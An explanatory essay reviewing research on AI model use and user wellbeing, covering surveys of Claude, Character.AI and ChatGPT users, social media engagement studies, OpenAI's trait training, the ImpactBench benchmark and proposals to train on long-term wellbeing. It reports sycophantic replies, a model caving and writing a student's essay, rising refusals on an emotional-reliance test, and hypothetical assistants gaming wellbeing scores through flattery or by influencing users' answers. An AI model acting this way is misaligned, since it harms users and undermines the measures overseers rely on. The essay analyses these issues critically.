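Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September for *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on December 2. It asked about their life satisfaction, how capable they felt, how well they knew their own minds, and their relationships. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* that these measures were at most negligibly related to minutes of use, active days, number of conversations or how long people had been using Claude. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, heavier users reported slightly higher life satisfaction and felt slightly more capable.

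Studies of other products found less favorable results. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk with chatbots that play characters. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes work by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that included a 28-day trial in which participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

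| Study | People | Record of use | Heavier use went with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude | 2,192, then 624 six months later | Company logs | No clear difference in wellbeing |
| Zhang and colleagues, Character.AI | 1,182, then 439 about a year later | Users' own reports | Slightly lower wellbeing |
| Phang and colleagues, ChatGPT trial | 981 who completed it | Company logs | More loneliness, less socializing, more emotional dependence |

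The Claude and Character.AI results differ less than they appear to, because the relationship between use and wellbeing on Character.AI was very weak. People whose use at follow-up was one standard deviation more intensive had wellbeing about 0.08 standard deviations lower, after adjusting for their earlier wellbeing and use.

If the usage logs were accurate, Anthropic would have noticed a true correlation of 0.20 between time spent with Claude and wellbeing, even with a crude questionnaire. 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix, puts the questionnaire's internal consistency, a rough guide to reliability, at 0.60 to 0.69. If the reliability was 0.65, the correlation would appear as 0.20 × √0.65, or 0.16, and the margin of error with about 2,000 people is roughly 0.04. However, the logs covered only 28 days and can't include time spent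 with other companies' assistants.

The result also doesn't show that training an assistant to increase time spent would be harmless. Suppose a new version pads its replies, so that everyone wastes ten more minutes a day and everyone's wellbeing falls by the same small amount. The correlation between time spent and wellbeing would be unchanged, because each measure shifted equally for all users. To find the loss, the company would have to compare wellbeing between the two versions.

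### The kind of use

Anthropic found a stronger relationship with what it calls intentionality, meaning whether people use AI deliberately and feel in control of how much they use it. Faisal reports correlations of 0.36 with self-knowledge, 0.29 with relationships, 0.21 with capability and 0.17 with life satisfaction. Most people considered themselves deliberate users, although 38 percent said they sometimes used AI out of habit.

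The contrast between 0.36 and almost nothing is partly due to method. Minutes came from logs, whereas people reported both their intentionality and their wellbeing in the same questionnaire. Campbell and Fiske warned that answers collected by the same method can agree because of the method. Someone inclined to describe herself favorably will do so on both subjects. The questions also overlap in content, since a person who says she understands her own decisions will probably also say she decides when to use AI. Life satisfaction overlaps least with intentionality and had the weakest correlation with it, which would account for only about 3 percent of the variation between people.

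Phang and colleagues had a better check on self-reports because they could compare some people's survey answers with their conversations. They received 4,076 survey responses from ChatGPT users and used automatic classifiers to look for signs of emotion in conversations. Among the roughly 400 people with both kinds of data, those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend expressed affection and sought support in more of their conversations. This supports the survey as a measure of how people use ChatGPT, but its questions were mostly about users' views of the product, not how their lives were going.

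The classifiers also showed that emotional use is unevenly spread. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most showed any given sign of emotional use in fewer than 1 percent of their conversations, but a few showed that sign in more than half.

Much of the difference between products could come from how people use them. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9 percent of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. On Character.AI, 42 percent of participants who were still using chatbots at follow-up described them as supportive companions. Working on a spreadsheet can take as much time away from friends as talking to a fictional partner, but only the fictional partner offers a substitute for them.

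### Feeling capable with an assistant at hand

Of Anthropic's four scores, only capability changed clearly over six months, falling from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. Faisal reports a drop of 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24. In that age group, 25 percent thought AI had weakened one of their skills, compared with 7 percent of people aged 45 or older.

Claude may not have caused the drop. According to 凤凰网, people who used it more in September than in March felt slightly more capable, if anything. September is also when many young people start a course or a job and find out how much they don't know. A comparison group of similar people who didn't use AI would have helped separate these explanations, but everyone in the study was a Claude user.

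The capability score may also measure the wrong thing. People who told interviewers that AI had weakened one of their skills did not rate themselves as less capable. 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), another Chinese account of the study, reports that 69 percent of the new skills people described depended on AI. A programmer who can build an app only with Claude might sincerely call herself capable, because the question doesn't specify whether to count what she can do only with AI. The Turkish students who practiced with an ordinary chatbot also didn't notice that they had learned less. A company that trained its assistant to raise this score could succeed by making users both more productive and more dependent.

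### Which came first?

Anthropic's survey can't show whether using a chatbot more makes people feel worse or whether people use it more when they already feel worse. Someone with nobody to consult might turn to Claude by reflex, which would produce a correlation between habitual use and poor relationships even if Claude had no effect on those relationships.

A panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, can provide better evidence because researchers can account for how people felt at the start. Zhang and colleagues did this and found no direct relationship between people's use at the start and their wellbeing a year later. Wellbeing was statistically related to whether people were still heavy users at follow-up. But they reported that use at the same time as their wellbeing, so a bad year could have caused both the heavy use and the low wellbeing.

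Zhang and colleagues think that chatbots lower wellbeing by displacing human company. People who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each additional standard deviation of in-person time was associated with wellbeing about 0.15 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives a wellbeing loss of roughly 0.025 standard deviations through reduced contact.

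Their abstract attributes the link between use and wellbeing mainly to less in-person contact, but these figures suggest contact played a smaller role. The part of the link that contact did not explain was 0.06, more than twice the part it did explain. That 0.06 was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that it was zero. The researchers also asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't show that anyone's contact had fallen. The experiment that randomly assigned people to give up AI is better evidence for the displacement theory, because those people then saw more of others.

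The ChatGPT trial randomly assigned which version people used and what they talked about, but not how long they used it, so its finding that longer use was associated with loneliness is observational. Participants as a whole ended the month less lonely but socializing less, and the trial had no comparison group that went without ChatGPT.

Phang and colleagues also found that voice users fared better than text users who spent the same amount of time. That comparison can mislead because the version people use can affect how long they spend. Suppose typical users spend 20 minutes with voice, but only lonely people spend that long with text. Among people who spent 20 minutes, voice users would then be less lonely than text users even if voice did them no good.

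### Who answers and who asks

Only 28 percent of Anthropic's participants and 37 percent of the Character.AI users answered their second survey. In the ChatGPT trial, 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the month. How much this dropout biases the results depends on why people left.

The main reason Character.AI participants did not return was that about 60 percent of the original sample were no longer active on the website through which the researchers had recruited them. People with higher wellbeing and people who used chatbots more intensively were also less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they had measured, but this could not fully account for unmeasured ones.

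Anthropic recruited active, paying users for its first survey, so it missed anyone who had already found Claude useless or bad for them and cancelled. If 100 of 1,000 subscribers feel worse because of heavy use and 70 of them cancel, the remaining 930 subscribers available to survey will include only 30 of those 100 people.

Products also change while researchers study them. 凤凰网 reports that 8 percent of women's conversations in the spring sample contained clearly sycophantic replies, but by September the rate was mostly below 1 percent. Zhang and colleagues could not tell how Character.AI had changed its chatbots during the year.

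Company researchers have a conflict of interest, and they also choose the questions. Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using established wellbeing scales. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, told Al Jazeera it would have been "fairly easy to employ psychometrically validated measures". Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, noted the conflict but thought the findings agreed with what he had seen elsewhere. The ChatGPT study involved OpenAI and still reported that the heaviest users were more dependent. Independent researchers don't have a company's logs, so they have to rely on what people remember about their use.

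### What people chose and what they said they wanted on social media

Researchers have studied time spent on social media for much longer. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking algorithm showed people what they wanted. The algorithm predicted which posts a user would reply to, share or linger on. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm increased time on the site.

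In February 2023 the researchers collected, for each of 806 users, the ten posts that the algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about each post, in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like it. The posts chosen by the algorithm expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the recent posts, and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm had chosen.

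Milli and colleagues expected the algorithm's posts to make people happier, because platforms test their algorithms partly on whether users come back. The posts did, but they also made people angrier, sadder and more anxious, so testing for return visits had evidently not screened out posts that upset people.

Stated preferences have faults too. People may say they don't want angry posts because that answer is more socially acceptable. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by what users said they wanted, the selected posts were less angry and hostile, but more of them may have been posts that users already agreed with. Assistants trained on users' ratings similarly tend to agree with users.

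Economists have used prices to separate habit from value. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) asked Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, then randomly chose some of them to do it. Those who deactivated reported higher wellbeing and used Facebook less after they returned. The price they asked for staying off Facebook also fell by 14 percent, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*

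Some of the price users first asked for giving up Facebook apparently reflected habit, or a wrong guess about life without it. But most of the price remained, and Allcott and colleagues concluded that Facebook gave its users substantial value. They also found that people who left knew less about the news, a loss that a wellbeing scale would not measure. The experiment took place just before the 2018 American midterm election, when a break from political posts may have been unusually welcome.

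Some platforms have combined engagement data with surveys. In a 2021 blog post, the YouTube executive Cristos Goodrow wrote that YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos out of five stars. It counts watch time as "valued" only when the rating is four or five, and trains a model to predict the ratings of viewers it didn't ask. If 90 percent of viewers value a ten-minute video, the video averages nine valued minutes per viewer, compared with three if only 30 percent value it.

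### What carries over to assistants

The gap between what people do and what they say they want, and the advice to measure both, probably carry over to assistants. In both settings, people also use the product out of habit and may misjudge how they would feel without it.

YouTube's remedy, counting valued minutes, works less well for assistants because people watch videos for the sake of watching but usually want to spend less time reading an assistant's reply. Suppose 90 percent of users value a one-minute answer and 50 percent value a padded version that takes six minutes. The short answer averages 0.9 valued minutes per user and the padded one averages 3, so training would favor the padded one. Counting valued answers would avoid this, but it would still depend on users' ability to judge the answer.

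Twitter's algorithm could only choose among posts that people had written, but an assistant writes its own replies, so training it for engagement can change the content itself. But an assistant has no feed of other people's arguments to keep users reading, and most requests end when the user has an answer. The social media results are most relevant to companion chatbots, where conversation is the purpose and has no obvious stopping point.

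### The case for counting use

Engagement measures have advantages over the surveys that reveal their faults. Logs cost almost nothing to collect and cover every user, including people who would never answer a questionnaire. If one user in a thousand develops an unusual pattern of use, a company with a million users has about 1,000 cases to examine, while a survey of 2,192 people would include about two. Logs also record behavior directly, whereas survey answers depend on what people remember or would like to believe.

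A further advantage of return visits is that people choose to make them. Someone who comes back to an assistant after a week has had time to find out whether its last answer worked. Return visits also measure something other than time spent, as the experiments on Chai's app showed.

Zhang and colleagues argue against making engagement a primary goal for companion chatbots, and their data give a reason to doubt that return visits measure benefit to users. With each standard deviation increase in how intensively people used chatbots at the start, the odds that they would still be using them a year later nearly doubled. Those who continued to use them intensively had slightly lower wellbeing.

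The evidence is more favorable for general assistants. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports on Anthropic's analysis of a million conversations from February 2026. People who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations more often than newer users, even after Anthropic controlled for task, model and country.

Experienced users may succeed more often because they have learned to use Claude better, or because the people it served badly have left. Suppose half of 100 new users succeed 80 percent of the time and the other half 60 percent, for an average of 70 percent. If 25 of the less successful users leave, the average among the rest rises to about 73 percent without anyone improving. These departures would make experience look more useful than it is, but they would also support using return visits as an outcome measure, because people would be leaving when the assistant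 did less for them.

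## Using long-term wellbeing as a training target

Ratings, completed tasks and return visits are all proxies for what happens to the user later. A company could instead ask users how their lives are going and train on the answers, though it would first have to decide what to ask, and no company appears to have done this with a deployed assistant.

### What to ask

Anderson and colleagues suggest starting with established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. They also propose narrower outcomes, including regret and progress towards goals. The questions below illustrate these measures and don't come from published scales.

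| What it measures | Illustrative question | How an assistant could raise the score and do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | How satisfied are you with your life overall? | Talk users out of ambitions they haven't yet met |
| Momentary mood | How cheerful do you feel right now? | Avoid unpleasant problems that need attention |
| Loneliness | How often do you feel you have no one to talk to? | Take the place of friends |
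| Autonomy | Do your decisions feel like your own? | Withhold a recommendation the user needs |
| Competence | How capable do you feel? | Do the work, then praise the user for it |
| Progress towards goals | How far have you come with the goal you set in March? | Encourage easy goals, or overwork |
| Regret | Would you make the same decision again? | Discourage every risk, or keep quiet about better options |

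Suppose a user is learning Spanish for a job in Madrid and asks for help with an email. One assistant writes it for her, and she feels relieved. Another has her try a draft first, which annoys her but teaches her some Spanish. Training on progress rather than mood favors the second assistant. Anderson and colleagues give the similar example of athletes, whose discomfort in the gym is part of achieving something they value.

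In real data, too, one score can change while another doesn't. According to 虎嗅网, the capability score in Anthropic's survey of Claude users fell while the relationships score stayed stable, although 7 percent turned to AI instead of asking someone for help. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely but no happier. A company could combine several scores into one, but an improvement of 0.10 standard deviations in loneliness, averaged with three unchanged scores, would appear as only 0.025.

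### Why the scores are hard to move

Anderson and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that short-term gains in wellbeing may not last, because people adapt to changes in their lives. Suppose a new assistant improves a user's mood by 0.20 standard deviations, and half of the remaining gain fades each month. After three months, only 0.025 is left. A questionnaire given then would accurately measure the user's mood, but a company that relied on it would miss the earlier weeks when the user felt better. Adaptation can also hide losses. Someone who has drifted away from his friends may feel no worse after a year, though he might still think he had lost something.

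Shifting standards are a different problem, because a person's rating can change when what it measures has not, or move in the opposite direction. A beginner rates her programming 4 out of 5 in January. By June she has built an app and met professional programmers, and she rates herself 3. Training on her ratings would penalize the assistant that taught her. Asking her in June to rate her January ability again can reveal the shift. If she now says 2, she has improved by a point on her new standard, provided she remembers January accurately. A shift like this might explain part of the fall in reported capability among Claude users.

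Even without these problems, one conversation has very little effect on a general wellbeing score. If the people who gave up AI for two weeks would otherwise have had five conversations a day, or 70 in all, the drop of 0.10 standard deviations in their loneliness averages about 0.0014 per conversation. Detecting an effect that small would take nearly 8 million people in each of two groups. The average also hides the rare conversation that matters a great deal, such as one that persuades someone to see a doctor.

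Narrower questions are much more sensitive. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, regret differed so much between the two assistants that about 20 people per group would usually be enough to detect it. A company could ask the tenant a month later whether the notice period she was given turned out to be right. It would learn far more about that conversation from her answer than from her life satisfaction, but nothing about whether she had come to rely on the assistant too much.

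### Signals that are available sooner

Because delayed outcomes are sparse rewards, Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal that could represent them, from least to most expensive. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it over several weeks can delay an honest look at the situation.

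The signal that takes the fewest resources scores each reply for behavior that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty. Another signal, which takes more, comes from a model that forecasts the long-term outcome from the conversation so far. Each reply earns the change in the forecast, and the measured outcome replaces the forecast after the last reply. If the forecast starts at 0.40, rises to 0.50 after the first of two replies, and the outcome is 0.30, the replies earn +0.10 and −0.20. The total is −0.10, the outcome minus the first forecast, so raising the forecast without improving the outcome adds nothing to the total. If the company uses a final forecast instead of measuring the outcome, it loses this protection and is again training on a surrogate.

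The type of signal that is hardest to collect compares whole series of conversations by their outcomes, such as regret or greater clarity. It doesn't require assigning credit to individual replies, but someone has to record how each series ended. So far, researchers have mostly developed the type that is easiest to collect.

### OpenAI's beneficial traits

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, describes how OpenAI trained a model on 15 traits. These include truthfulness, protecting the weaker party when power is unequal, and "option-preserving patience", which means considering delayed effects and keeping future choices open. A language model wrote conversations that tested these traits in 12 fields, such as health, education and law. In one conversation, a user can't find a medical study that the assistant cited earlier.

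Each conversation came with its own criteria. In the example, a good reply withdraws the claim, invents no new citations and offers only claims the user can check. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't specify who or what applied the criteria during training. Presumably another language model did, since people could hardly supply so many judgments.

These conversations made up 5 percent of the training data. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the model scored 0.607, compared with 0.406 for a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. It also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception, reward hacking and health advice. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 of them, and the model was significantly worse on three others.

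OpenAI trained a third model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model showed no significant improvement on any of ten evaluations, while the trait-trained model improved on seven. The difference therefore came from the reward rather than the choice of conversations, and a general reward for helpfulness did not produce these traits.

Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products, which is better evidence than invented prompts alone can provide. The average gain on those 16 was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 across all 53. In all 53, the researchers scored replies and did not measure what happened to the people who had written the prompts.

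On one test of whether the model encourages emotional reliance, the score rose from 0.825 to a perfect 1.000. The share of refusals also rose, from 7 to 40 percent on the test and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday conversations. Refusals don't fully explain the improvement, because the score also rose on prompts that both models answered. But the test counts a refusal as a success whether the lonely person turned away calls a friend or has no one to call.

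### ImpactBench and its judge

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, drew on 26 sets of tests to define 809 metrics. Each metric is a behavior that experts consider good or bad for users, such as encouraging them to reflect on their own reasoning or calling them by pet names. Each metric has three scenarios, and each scenario has a teenage and an adult version. Running all of these on ten models produced 48,540 conversations.

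Claude Sonnet 5 played the users for up to six turns, with instructions to press for a failure. GPT-5.6 Luna then judged whether the behavior had occurred. The models showed desirable behavior in 68.7 percent of the relevant conversations and avoided harmful behavior in 53.1 percent. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behavior only 16.3 percent of the time. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 first asked a student for his ideas, then gave in and wrote his entire essay. Because the simulated users pressed for failures, these figures don't measure how often these behaviors occur in ordinary use.

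A panel of 19 outside experts reviewed conversations for 18 of the metrics. The judge agreed with most of the experts in 83.3 percent of cases. Two judges who decided by tossing coins would also agree fairly often, so researchers use Cohen's kappa to allow for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa of 0.667 implies chance agreement of about 50 percent, because (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) is 0.667. The judge's agreement with the experts was therefore two thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If the judge and the experts had each found the behavior in 80 percent of conversations, chance agreement would have been 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent, and the same 83.3 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.48.

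This is respectable, but the experts' judgments were a weak standard. Several experts reviewed the same conversations for only four metrics, and pairs of them agreed between 44.4 and 73.3 percent of the time. They agreed least about whether an assistant was helping a student learn step by step, so some of the poor results for learning may reflect an unclear standard. On one set of metrics about interfering with users' planning, all ten models failed to avoid harmful behavior every time. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say this needs further checking before anyone attributes the result to the models. GPT-5.6 Luna, which came second overall, also judged its own conversations, and this may or may not have affected its ranking.

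Even a kappa of 1 would show only that the judge and the experts recognize the same behavior. In the trial with Turkish students, for example, everyone might agree that the tutor gave hints instead of answers, but only the exam could show how much the students had learned. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe their metrics as proxies and write that passing an autonomy metric doesn't show that users become more autonomous. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to models that score high or low, then follow them.

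### An opt-in mode

At ICML, a machine-learning conference, Anderson and colleagues proposed in 2026 that developers offer at least one mode optimized for users' long-term wellbeing, which people could choose to turn on. Developers would still use ordinary preference training for coding, summaries and similar work.

| Choice | Usual training | Wellbeing mode |
|---|---|---|
| When to measure success | At the end of the assistant's turn | Later, by outcomes such as clarity, regret and progress |
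| Whose interests count | The current user's | The user's, with limits on harm to others and checks on which groups get agreement or criticism |
| What role the assistant plays | It complies unless a safety rule applies | The user chooses the role and can overrule the assistant |

An assistant could act as a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with the user, or a coach that challenges the user. A coach would have to give brief reasons for disagreeing, based on evidence or the user's own goals. It might also notice a pattern, such as repeated requests for reassurance or signs of lost sleep, and ask whether the user wants a different kind of help.

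The second choice, whose wellbeing to measure, is easy to overlook. Suppose a man asks whether to stop helping his sister care for their father. If he stops, he may be in a better mood and have more free time for months, and a questionnaire that only he fills in would show a success but leave out his sister's wellbeing. Anderson and colleagues would add limits on harm to others, but they don't say how large a loss to her should outweigh his gain.

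Their proposal has not been tested, and its voluntary design makes it awkward to test. People who choose a coach may already be more determined than those who don't, so comparing the two groups could be misleading. A company could instead offer the mode to a random half of its users. But if a fifth of them accept and gain 0.10 standard deviations, the average gain across everyone offered it is only 0.02, which again takes about 39,000 people in each group to detect. Finding volunteers first and making a random half of them wait would require only about 1,600 people per group.

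### Objections

Some people will find a mode that aims to improve their lives paternalistic. Anderson and colleagues reply that users choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement and can overrule it or switch it off, although they concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. Their reply works well for open disagreement but less well for influence that users don't notice, such as which options the assistant mentions first, because users can't overrule it if they don't know it's there. Training on a distant outcome could encourage such influence if it raises the score.

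Privacy is a harder problem than it is with ratings because the company would be asking about loneliness, relationships and regret. Anderson and colleagues call for voluntary follow-ups that collect as little data as possible, and point out that companies already optimize for engagement, which can also affect people's lives. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't make the new data less sensitive. A company needs only group averages to compare two versions of an assistant, but to train on outcomes it has to link each person's answers to their conversations.

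Philosophers also disagree about what makes a life go well. Some emphasize pleasure, while Aristotle emphasized virtuous activity and Martha Nussbaum the fulfillment of human potential. A parent with a newborn may be exhausted, often miserable and certain that she is doing the most important thing in her life. Anderson and colleagues don't choose among these theories. They want developers to treat competing goals separately and disclose what each mode optimizes. Disclosure helps users choose, but the developer still has to decide how much an hour of bad mood counts against progress towards a goal.

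The most important objection for construct validity is that a wellbeing score would itself become a target. The assistant could teach users to describe their lives more favorably, or drive away unhappy users before the survey. Liang and colleagues guarded against gaming by using a simulator with no access to the conversation, but this doesn't work when the outcome comes from a user who has been talking to the assistant for months. Anderson and colleagues would train on several separate goals and set explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. This would make gaming harder, but each limit would also need a valid measure.

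### Reward, limit or periodic check

Companies could use wellbeing in three ways, which differ in how strongly training pushes on the score.

| Design | How it works | Data it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Training tries to raise wellbeing | Outcomes linked to individual conversations, or a forecast of them | The assistant can learn to influence the answers |
| Limit | Training raises other measures, but may not reduce wellbeing by more than a set amount | Frequent estimates of wellbeing, or rules about specific behavior | Training may use up the whole allowance |
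| Periodic check | The company compares finished versions and changes the other rewards if wellbeing falls | Group averages, a few times a year | Some users have already had the worse version |

Only the first design would involve actively looking for ways to make people's lives better, and it would be the best of the three if the measure were valid and sensitive. But existing questionnaires give such a weak signal that a company would in practice train on forecasts or on behavior like OpenAI's traits.

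A limit on wellbeing loss gives the assistant no incentive to influence the wellbeing score until training reaches the limit. After that, the assistant can gain by influencing the score, just as it can under a reward. Suppose each increase in flattery raises ratings by 2 points and lowers wellbeing by 0.01 standard deviations, and the company tolerates a loss of 0.03. Training will add three increases, because each one improves the ratings and the total loss stays within the limit. Limits therefore suit behavior that a company can define and wants to nearly eliminate, such as encouraging someone to hide a problem from their family. They suit small changes in life satisfaction less well, because no one could measure those often enough to enforce the limit.

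A periodic check requires the least from the wellbeing measure. The company randomly assigns volunteers to the old or new version of the assistant, collects their ratings, and asks about their lives some weeks later. If ratings rise with each update while wellbeing stays flat or falls, the ratings no longer track wellbeing. The company can supplement the questionnaires by analyzing real conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did in their study of disempowerment.

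Like ratings, a check becomes a target if a company uses it to choose between versions of an assistant. If 1,600 people test each of five equally good versions, the best will appear about 0.03 standard deviations above average by luck alone. The company can avoid this error by testing the chosen version again on new people. Anderson and colleagues recommend using follow-up surveys for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them. Periodic checks would also produce the data needed for that validation.
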